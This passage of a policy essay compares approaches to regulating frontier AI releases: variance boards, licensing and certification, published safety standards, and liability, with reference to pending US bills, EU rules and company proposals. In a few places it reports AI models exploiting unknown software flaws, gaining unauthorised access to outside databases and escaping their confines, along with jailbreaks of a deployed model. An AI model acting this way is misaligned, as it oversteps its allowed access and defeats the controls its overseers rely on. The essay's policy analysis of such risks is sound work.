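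A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for ten years in all. The company would have to report any harm within 72 hours, and customers would keep their existing rights to sue for damages. Each year the director would recommend to Congress which rules to amend or repeal, based on what companies had done safely without them. Congress had not passed the bill by February 2026, when the entry for the *SANDBOX Act* (2025) in the AGORA database was last collected.

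The European Union's exception is much narrower. Its AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the act's requirements, before a company sells a high-risk system such as software for screening job applicants. Under Article 46, a national authority may temporarily allow a particular system to be used before the assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. The authority must still conclude that the system meets the substantive requirements, and other member states and the European Commission have 15 days to object. In an emergency, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system and ask for permission during or after its use. If the national authority refuses, they must stop using the system at once and discard the results.

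Article 46 allows a delay in paperwork, while the American waivers exempt their holders from a rule. None of the three was designed for deciding whether to release a frontier model.

### How an AI board would work

Nobody appears to have proposed a zoning-style board for AI by name. The existing waivers have most of the features such a board would need, and a legislature could combine them as follows.

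The system would begin with a default rule, the equivalent of the zoning code. The rule would set published limits on dangerous abilities, such as helping an attacker break into a computer network, and list the safeguards that a developer must have. Models below the first limit, which would include most releases, could go on sale without the board's review. Models above it would need a special permit, and models above a second, higher limit could not be sold unless the board granted a variance.

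Suppose a developer's model crosses the first limit because it is very good at finding software flaws. The developer's application would include its test results, a description of the safeguards, the results of attempts to break them, and a plan for who gets access and when. The developer would have to prove its case, as the baker must. Government testers, such as those at CAISI, would repeat the most important tests, because the board could not judge from the applicant's evidence alone whether the developer had been careful or was merely persuasive.

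The board would then publish a summary and hold a hearing. It would have to invite the people most exposed to misuse, such as hospital managers, power companies and the volunteers who maintain widely used software, rather than nearby landowners. They might know something the developer does not, for example that hospitals need three months to install a security fix. The board would examine working attack methods in a closed session to keep them from the public.

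The board would then issue a written decision with reasons and conditions. It might let 50 vetted security teams use the model for a month, then open it to everyone if no serious incident occurred. It might require a classifier that blocks attack requests, or incident reports within 72 hours, like those in the SANDBOX Act. It could also set a rule for jailbreaks in advance, requiring the developer to fix any above a stated severity within a set number of days or restrict access. In June, by contrast, Anthropic had to switch off Fable before anyone had agreed on what would count as a fix.

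Before an open-weight release, the board could require a trial period on the developer's own servers, since it could not enforce any conditions afterwards.

The last step is the variance, which would allow a model or use that the rule forbids. Almost no AI developer would meet New York's hardship tests, so the legislature would need a different test. It could base the test on public need, as Article 46 does, instead of on the company's loss. Suppose a laboratory tracing an outbreak needs a model without the usual biology filter. The developer would have to show that the rule blocks this particular work, that no permitted model would be adequate, and that it is asking for the smallest exception that would be. The board might then approve the model for that laboratory alone, for six months. If ten laboratories made the same request, the problem would be the rule itself, and the board should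 send it back to the legislature, as Judge Finch held in the skating rink case.

### Favouritism and scale

Company-by-company waivers also let officials reward their friends. The Tech Oversight Project, a group that monitors the technology industry, warned that the SANDBOX Act would make it easier for AI companies to strike "sweetheart" deals with the White House. The group said large companies that donate to the president could get exemptions while smaller rivals remained bound by the rules, according to *Ted Cruz AI bill could let firms bribe Trump*. The bill's text gives this concern some support. The director who could overrule a reluctant agency would run a programme whose stated purpose is to encourage AI development, and the agency would have to consult industry and technical experts but not hold a public hearing.

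Defenders can reply that an exception need not be limited to one company. Under the same bill, the director could also propose a waiver on his own initiative, and if it succeeded, anyone could apply to use it on the published terms. This is only a partial answer, because a waiver that a company requested for itself would not automatically be open to its rivals. A legislature could fix this by opening every waiver to any applicant who meets the same conditions. Publishing the agreements, as Utah does, also helps because rivals can read the terms and ask for them.

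One objection is that officials cannot negotiate with every applicant. Utah had signed only three agreements by January 2026, almost two years after creating its programme. A frontier board might manage because it would have few applicants, but only if it did not have to approve individual customers and allowed most updates by right.

Defenders also argue that waivers become less common over time, because officials learn from them and change the rule. Zoning gives little reason to expect this to happen unprompted. In the North Carolina survey, 75% of the jurisdictions that answered listed the distance between a main building and its lot line among their three most common variance requests. Many boards were still hearing this request decades after their town had adopted its code. Utah, by contrast, drafted general rules within a year of the Doctronic agreement. Unlike a zoning board, its programme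 has an expiry date for every waiver and an office whose job includes recommending new rules.

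## The case for licensing developers or certifying models

Utah signed agreements with companies before drafting general rules. Supporters of licensing and certification want legislatures to write the rules first. A developer would still need approval before releasing a frontier model, but officials would judge the application by criteria they had already published. A developer that met the criteria could expect approval, much as a property owner whose plans comply with the zoning code can expect a building permit.

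Scholars call this approval regulation. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define it as regulation that requires a minimum of experiments on a product and a government licence that depends at least partly on them. The title refers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines companies may sell.

### A licence for the firm, a certificate for the model

A licence covers a developer, while a certificate covers a single model. Banks in the European Union need a licence to operate, and supervisors can revoke it. An official licensing an AI developer would similarly examine the company, checking whether it protects its weights from theft, assesses risks before training and keeps a register of incidents. An official certifying a model would check what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold.

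Licensing developers and certifying models each leave a gap. A certificate at release comes too late if thieves have already copied the weights, or if the company has used the model internally for months. A licence doesn't help when a careful company trains a model that turns out to be dangerous. Licences do make updates simpler, because a licensed developer could issue a new version without applying again, while officials who certify models must decide which changes need a new certificate.

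In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers rather than particular models or uses. A legislature could follow their advice by imposing duties on those developers without requiring them to hold a licence.

An early proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), suggested requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely and possibly another to develop one. The reason for a development licence was that a company could have its model stolen, or start using it, before any public launch. The paper pointed out that Americans already need a special certificate to test an experimental aircraft and must register with the government to hold certain dangerous pathogens.

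They thought licensing could be excessive for the models of 2023 and would make sense only if evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation looked inadequate. Regulators would also need agreed standards, reliable tests and enough expertise. The evidence of harm has been much stronger since Mythos Preview, at least for hacking.

Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, extended licensing to hardware. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to release it.

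OpenAI's Sam Altman also wanted licensing at the time, and asked Congress for a new agency that would license AI work above a certain capability level and could take the licence away. In response, Brookings, a Washington think tank, argued that a licence is inherently anti-competitive.

### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

A mass poisoning led Congress to give the FDA its power to approve drugs. In 1937 a drug company sold a liquid version of a common medicine for strep throat after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. It contained a poisonous chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) presents this as a warning for AI. A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, and gave the FDA 60 days to refuse it. In 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the deadline to 180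 days and required trials to show that a drug was both safe and effective.

Today a company first studies a drug's doses and toxicity, then tests it on people in several phases involving thousands of patients. A team of FDA experts then takes six to ten months to decide whether to approve it.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of an aircraft before anyone sells it. The manufacturer and the agency agree on tests to show whether the design meets federal safety regulations. Engineers put heavy loads on the structure and fly prototypes in harsh conditions. If the design passes, the FAA issues a type certificate. A separate production certificate lets the manufacturer build copies, so the FAA approves both the product and the company's ability to make it. The agency can also ground a certified aircraft, as it did with the Boeing 737-9 MAX in early 2024.

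Salvador (2024) counted two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, in a system with more than ten million flights a year. Pilots, air traffic controllers and airlines also contributed to that record, and certification has sometimes failed. The FAA certified the 737 MAX 8 before two of them crashed abroad in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

A company needs a construction permit before it builds a nuclear power plant and an operating licence before it switches the reactor on. It may also have to submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the plant is acceptably safe. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes phasing in a similar system for AI. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit safety cases for them, and eventually need approval to train a model and to release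 it.

### How a model would earn a certificate

Salvador worked out how the FAA's procedure might apply to AI, using a hypothetical agency in the Department of Energy. A company planning a training run above a set amount of computing would first apply for permission, describing the model, the timetable, the abilities it expected the model to develop during training, and its security measures.

While the agency monitored the training, it and the developer would write a certification basis, a list of requirements for release, and plan an experiment to test each one. One requirement might be that the model gives a novice no useful help in making a pathogen. To test this, volunteers with no training in biology might try to plan the work, some with the model and some with only a search engine.

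After training, the company would run the experiments and the agency would check the results. If the model met every requirement, the agency would issue a deployment card. The card would state where and how the company could release the model, and what safety and security measures it had to maintain afterwards.

This procedure is an imperfect way to set criteria in advance, because the company would already have started training when it negotiated its list, and a rival might negotiate a different one. The FAA limits this problem by drawing each list from published regulations. An AI agency would have to write the equivalent regulations first.

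Salvador also doubted that a threshold based on computing power would catch the right models for long, because developers keep finding ways to get better performance from less of it. The best model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters. By late 2023 a model with 7 billion outperformed it on a widely used test.

### Where frontier AI fits badly

Carpenter and Ezell, who study the FDA's system more closely, are less confident that it would transfer. They identify four areas of weak fit.

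Regulators would struggle to define the product. A drug is a fixed substance at a fixed dose, but a developer keeps updating its model and can sell the same weights with different safeguards, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos.

The harms are also harder to quantify than a drug's side effects. A trial can estimate how often a medicine damages the liver, but nobody can assign a sound probability to a kind of attack that no one has tried. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty.

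One of the best reasons to require approval before release is that a powerful model can harm people who have never used it. A hacker can use one to attack them, and a pathogen made with its help could infect millions. Those people never agreed to the risk, and paying damages afterwards would not undo an epidemic. A drug trial on patients measures the right group because a bad drug mainly hurts the people who take it, but testing a model on its own users would miss most of the harm to others.

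Finally, one company may train a model, another adapt it and a third run it for customers, so a regulator would have to decide which of them needs approval for what.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that a simple copy of approval regulation would not suit frontier AI. They think governments could overcome some of the difficulties by experimenting with policy, learning from other forms of AI regulation, and improving their tests.

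### What American law would allow

An American licensing law would probably face a free speech challenge under the First Amendment. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) starts from the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The government treated encryption as a military export, so he needed a licence to publish Snuffle. A federal court ruled in 1996 that his source code was speech. An appeals court ruling in 1999 did not extend that protection to object code, the version that a machine reads. Neither ruling binds other courts today.

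Mark and Scher think that model weights resemble object code because they are instructions to a machine and engineers do not discuss them number by number. Courts would therefore probably not protect the weights as speech, but would protect the training algorithms, which people write, read and debate. They would probably also protect text that a person produces with a model, as that person's own speech.

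Because the Supreme Court has never settled these questions, Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to prepare for the stricter answer. A law that makes people get a licence before they speak is a prior restraint. Courts generally accept one only if the licensing body has clear standards, decides promptly, allows appeals to a court and bears the burden of justifying a refusal. The June 2026 order against Fable had no published standard and allowed little access to a judge.

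The burden of proof would be the hardest of these conditions for a system modelled on the FDA to meet. A drug company must prove that its product is safe, and the baker must justify her variance. If courts treated a model release as speech, the agency would instead have to prove that the model was dangerous, while knowing far less about it than the developer.

A rule aimed at what a model says, such as a ban on instructions for making bioweapons, would also have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Courts are more lenient with rules that apply regardless of content. Mark and Scher expect a carefully drafted scheme to pass either test. They cite a 2010 decision in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from training two designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that either was about to attack the United States.

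Mark and Scher see administrative law as the bigger obstacle. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political importance. Two years later, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of their statutes. Mark and Scher find no existing agency with the power to license frontier models, so Congress would have to pass a law.

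The agency would then need months to write its criteria. White House officials can take up to 90 days to review a draft rule. The public normally gets 30 to 60 days to comment, or up to 180 on a complex rule, and a second White House review can take another 90 days. If both reviews run to their limit, these steps take seven or eight months, or about a year for a complex rule, not counting drafting. Developers update their models faster than that. Congress could, however, exempt the agency from some of these steps.

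### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

Two leading developers published plans for a federal law in June 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require government testing but leave the release decision to the company. In its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), Anthropic asked for a legal power to block or deter dangerous releases.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of the most capable models, with thresholds still to be set | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
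| Who tests | CAISI, before public release | The developer, with an independent evaluator reviewing its work |
| Government powers over a risky model | Recommending safeguards | Fines, bans on further releases and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use |
| State laws on the same risks | Federal law replaces them | They stay unless the federal law is at least as strong |

OpenAI's position had changed since Altman asked for an agency that could revoke licences. Under the blueprint, testing would become compulsory only after CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had developed enough expertise. The company would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the company could release the model without penalty.

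In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critical reading of the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) argues that an evaluator who cannot withhold permission is not really a gatekeeper. Publicity and liability might discipline companies over most risks, but neither would reverse a catastrophe. Khan also objects that the deadline would weaken the system when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

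Anthropic published its plan on 10 June, two days before the order against Fable. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that AI is advancing too fast for transparency alone to be enough. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the FAA as his model, according to The Decoder. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that the proposals went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

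But the plan stops short of what the FAA does. A manufacturer cannot sell a new airliner design until the FAA approves it, while Anthropic's plan does not make developers wait for an official's approval. The agency could act if it found one of four violations:

1. the developer had not completed and published the required documents or evaluation;
2. the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
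3. the evaluator had too little time or access;
4. the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

Anthropic offers Congress several ways to limit the agency further. One is to make the agency sue for any penalty or ban, which would place the burden of proof on the government, as the free speech cases may require. Another is to forbid the agency to act on its own view of the risk, which would leave the most important judgement to a private evaluator hired by the developer. Anthropic acknowledges that companies might shop around for a lenient evaluator, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Khan, criticising a similar feature of OpenAI's plan, points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government staff could do the assessments themselves.

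Members of Congress have since drafted stronger measures. A Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The Ban Superintelligence Act would require companies to get a permit from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work on "advanced" AI, a term the department's secretary would define and could keep changing (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*).

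### An agency without sound tests

The permit in the Ban Superintelligence Act would nominally be a licence, but a company could not tell from the statute whether it needed one. This kind of uncertainty is the main objection to licensing and certification. If officials cannot measure how dangerous a model is, they have to rely on their own judgement of each one, as a zoning board would. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, already accuses the Trump administration of regularly preventing releases based on unspecified criteria.

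Most supporters of licensing concede that the tests are weak. In 2024, Smith described the science of evaluating AI as in its infancy. Two years later, Khan found no agreed method for measuring the risk that people lose control of a model, or even how useful the model is for hacking or making weapons.

Definitions are a problem too. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring companies to report serious cyber incidents, and four years later officials had still not settled which incidents count. Khan adds that an agency that can easily revise its standards has wide discretion. Requiring it to consult the public before each change would limit that discretion but bring back the months of delay.

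Defenders can reply that criteria need to cover only what officials can check. Testers can observe whether a model breaks into a browser, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, so a statute could start with hacking and add other dangers as tests improve. For dangers that are harder to measure, officials could enforce rules about the process. Three of Anthropic's four violations are of this kind. An official can establish that an evaluator had too little access to a model without deciding how dangerous the model is.

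The history of drug approval supports starting with incomplete criteria. Congress required evidence that drugs were safe 24 years before it required evidence that they worked, and the early law still let the FDA keep some dangerous products off the market. An AI agency would have less room to learn from mistakes, however, because it could not recall open weights the way inspectors recalled a poisonous medicine in 1937.

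Published criteria would also leave officials some discretion, as China's pass marks for chatbots do.

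## The case for published standards or liability, without prior approval

Under standards-based regulation, an AI developer could release a model when it chose, whereas a property owner needs a permit to build even if her plans comply with the zoning code. Legislators would publish duties for every covered company. Officials would audit the companies' work, fine them for violations and, in the worst cases, order a model off the market. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws along these lines, though not all of them include the power to stop a model. Other opponents of licensing want little new regulation and would rely on lawsuits, insurance and voluntary testing.

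### Rules that developers write for themselves

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. It would also have set up a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee their development, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025 without the ban or the board.

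SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a frontier AI framework that explains how they measure and reduce catastrophic risks and protect unreleased weights from theft. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must follow the framework and review it every year. Before releasing a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a transparency report on the model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessment results.

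California's AI safety law requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, according to Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law*. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

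No official approves the framework or the report. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. But a large developer violates the law if it breaks its own published promises. This resembles a zoning system in which each landowner writes her own code and the town sues her only if she departs from it.

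New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature had first passed a version that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped the ban and follows California's law, but it shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

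The European Union is stricter. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10²⁵ training operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, offers one way to meet the act's other duties. Its safety chapter commits developers to assess their most capable models for four dangers: hacking, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer decides in advance how much risk is acceptable, promises not to release a model that exceeds that level, and sends regulators a report on each model. It normally has to bring in outside evaluators. The shortest deadline for reporting an incident is two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

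Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also test a model itself and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. California's attorney general has no comparable power under SB 53.

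### A year of SB 53

Supporters of California's SB 53 designed it partly to gather evidence. Legislators who act early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, California responds to this dilemma by trusting developers to design their own precautions, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and giving public bodies ways to check it. Better rules can come later, as they did in Utah.

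During the year after SB 53 passed, AI models exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Ziosi and her co-authors think the state still has to settle basic questions, including which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. They also want stronger outside evaluation, fuller reporting of serious incidents and a plan for AI that automates its own development. They call the law a critical first step, although two of them have since joined organisations with a stake in it, one the office that receives the incident reports and the other Anthropic.

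The law's main weakness is that a developer can revise its promises or interpret them generously. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, and that no outside standard stopped them. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model high for cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against the model pursuing its own aims. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

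When a zoning code is ambiguous, a zoning board decides what it means. Under SB 53, the company interprets its own framework first, and the attorney general has to sue to establish a different interpretation.

Outsiders also cannot yet tell how well the incident reports work, because the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. In September 2026, ARI (2026) and at least 17 other groups complained to Senate leaders that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. The groups asked for binding standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further.

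### What Congress is considering

Several bills in Congress would give these duties federal force. Few of them would make a developer wait for approval.

| Proposal | What must happen before release | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Act | The NSA gets access 21 days ahead | None |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | The developer submits the model for government testing, but doesn't have to pass | A ban on release for developers that refuse to take part |
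| AI Kill Switch Act | The developer must be able to slow, suspend or shut down the model | Emergency orders from the Homeland Security Department |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Senators are still negotiating the tests | An order blocking release, which the developer can challenge in federal court |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The developer publishes a transparency report, at the latest on release | Emergency orders lasting 45 or 90 days |
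| Cantwell's principles | An independent auditor confirms that the model meets federal standards | Undecided |
| SAFE AI Act outline | The developer has a safety framework, and outsiders check its work | Emergency orders |
| MONITOR Act | The government approves the model | Refusing approval |

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act is the mildest of the bills. It would let the NSA examine a model but not block it or make the developer fix it, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The 2025 evaluation bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal would place the testing programme in the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Both senators were pressing for a vote in September 2026, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol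 Hill* (2026). The Kill Switch Act followed OpenAI's disclosure in July that two of its models had escaped their confines, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

The Senate draft would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, a requirement that lawyers call a duty of care. The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The duty is a standard in Kaplow's sense, because officials and judges would decide case by case what counted as reasonable. The draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks, according to Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate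 known major risks* (2026). Negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, according to Stan. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Senator Ted Cruz said a committee could not take up the bill until after the November election, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the standards-based bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, first released a nearly 300-page draft called the Great American AI Act. In July, Obernolte introduced the shorter bill, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) explains. A developer's duties grow with its size:

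- Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a transparency report and report serious incidents.
- A large developer, with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years, must also publish and follow a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year.
- A very large developer, with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over the same period, must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

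As the Foundation for American Innovation points out, a large developer's auditor would check only whether the company follows its chosen framework. The verifier would judge whether the framework and the precautions are adequate. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A verifier would need much the same judgement to apply that test as a zoning board needs to weigh an area variance, but the developer could release its model without waiting for the verifier's conclusion.

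The government would license the verifiers, but developers would hire them. To keep verifiers honest, the bill would make officials revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to lack adequate precautions, unless the verifier shows that it reported the fault and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. ARI doubts that enough competent firms exist yet and wants government staff to do this work at first.

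The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The secretary would have to state the grounds for each order and what the developer must do to get it lifted. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day.

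In June, Anthropic received a letter that gave no specifics. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would have received reasons and a hearing, and the Commerce Department would have had to explain how a narrow jailbreak threatened 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The bill would also make orders issued under this process the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. Officials could still restrict a model for another reason, such as keeping sensitive technology from foreigners, so it is not clear that the bill would have prevented the export directive.

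The bill would also let officials raise its threshold for computing power but not lower it. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, as they have learned to build better chatbots with far fewer parameters, the agency would have to ask Congress to extend the law to those models.

The July version would also have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, and its drafters aimed this at SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the lawyer Charlie Bullock had already called the earlier draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought that overriding state laws would make it do more harm than good. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act so that it would no longer override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

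### The proposals that require approval

In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles that would keep covered models off the market until an independent audit confirmed that they met federal standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write the standards, including special ones for open-source models, according to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). This is in effect certification by a private auditor instead of an official. A committee aide told Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) that the enforcement mechanism was undecided and could include civil or criminal penalties.

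The November House plans would not require prior approval. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. It combines safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties with a targeted emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, a Republican from Utah, said developers should be able to show that they had "done their homework" before wide release, and that the bill would bring in outsiders to check that work. States could adopt stronger protections.

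Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, from early December, would require government approval before release. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Of these proposals, only the MONITOR Act and the Ban Superintelligence Act, through its permit for "advanced" AI, would make developers wait for an official's consent.

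The administration is also borrowing from the standards-based approach. Its Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues.

### Rejecting approval altogether

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, said officials were considering an order that would require advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. Castro responded for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*.

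Castro thinks the comparison with drugs is wrong because an AI model is an information product, closer to software or a book. American law generally punishes fraud or defamation after publication instead of requiring permission to publish. He also expects approval to be slow, citing the five to nine years the Federal Aviation Administration takes to review a new aircraft. Officials cleared GPT-5.6 in 13 days, so aircraft reviews may be a poor guide to how long AI reviews take.

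Castro also warns that officials would use approval to punish or favour companies. He argues that Anthropic's dispute with the military would have gone very differently if the government could easily have held up the company's products. About a month later, the Commerce Department shut off Anthropic's best models. The shutdown supports Castro's fear of political control, although nobody has shown that the dispute caused the order. It also weakens his remedy, because officials acted without any approval law. Rejecting a licensing bill would leave those existing powers in place, while the FRONTIER Act would at least require reasons, deadlines and a hearing for some of them.

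Castro wants Congress to fund more testing at CAISI, which the developers have mostly welcomed. He contrasts this collaboration with what he sees as the European Union's adversarial system of compliance and penalties. He also wants much better cybersecurity, since attackers were already exploiting outdated and unpatched systems before frontier AI.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made an earlier case against licensing in *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023). They argued that licensing works only if few people can afford to build the licensed technology, and they expected the cost of training a capable model to keep falling. Licensing would also concentrate the market, and if thousands of products relied on the same few models, one flaw could expose all of them. They preferred to strengthen the defences that attackers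 must get past.

Costs have not fallen enough at the frontier to support this argument, since the FRONTIER Act's drafters expect developers there to spend billions of dollars. A government could find and license those few companies, but it would have more trouble licensing the developers of cheaper models that later match theirs. Licensing could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability but probably not prevent it.

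In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor developed the argument into a general preference for resilience, a society's ability to absorb attacks and recover. They still opposed restricting AI to a few trusted companies, but they supported gathering evidence through measures such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection. SB 53 includes both, so their later position is compatible with much of the standards-based approach, though not with the power to stop a model.

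### Lawsuits and insurance

Without approval or binding standards, the threat of paying damages would have to make developers careful. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compares this approach with regulation. Lawsuits have the advantage when companies understand the risks of their products better than regulators do. Another advantage is that courts spend money only on cases where harm occurs. Regulation works better when the harm could exceed what the company can pay, or when victims are unlikely to sue successfully.

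Frontier AI has all four features. Developers know far more about their models than officials do, and most releases cause no disaster. But a catastrophe could bankrupt any developer. As an invented example, suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion in damage, and the developer could pay at most $100 billion. The expected damage is $2 billion, but the developer's expected bill is only $100 million. A $200 million safeguard that halved the risk would cut the expected damage by $1 billion but the developer's expected bill by only $50 million, so a developer that cared only about money would not buy it.

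Victims would also struggle to prove their case. A hospital may never learn which model helped a hacker break in, and the developer would blame the hacker. In October 2026 a House Democrat proposed a bill to make such suits easier, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Easier suits would help with ordinary harms but would not give the developer more money to pay for a catastrophe. The liability for severe harms in OpenAI's June blueprint has the same limit.

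Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should award punitive damages after small accidents that could have been much worse. If a model helped someone cause a minor outbreak that might easily have become an epidemic, the developer would pay damages based partly on the harm the epidemic would have caused. This would give developers a financial reason to prevent catastrophes. The method works only if a smaller accident happens first and a court can estimate how much worse it could have been.

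Compulsory insurance could help too. An insurer that had to pay for damage would inspect developers and charge careless ones more. But insurers limit what they cover, and in 2025 several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude claims involving AI, according to the *Financial Times*. Congress faced a similar shortage of cover for nuclear power in 1957. The Price-Anderson Act capped what a reactor's owner could owe and had the government pay for some of the damage beyond the owner's private insurance, but owners still needed a licence.

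### Models that nobody can recall

Published duties protect against catastrophes better than lawsuits do, because officials can act before anyone is hurt. These duties are harder to rely on when a developer releases a model's weights. Under SB 53, a developer could publish its transparency report and its weights on the same day. The European Commission could order a recall, but it could not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.

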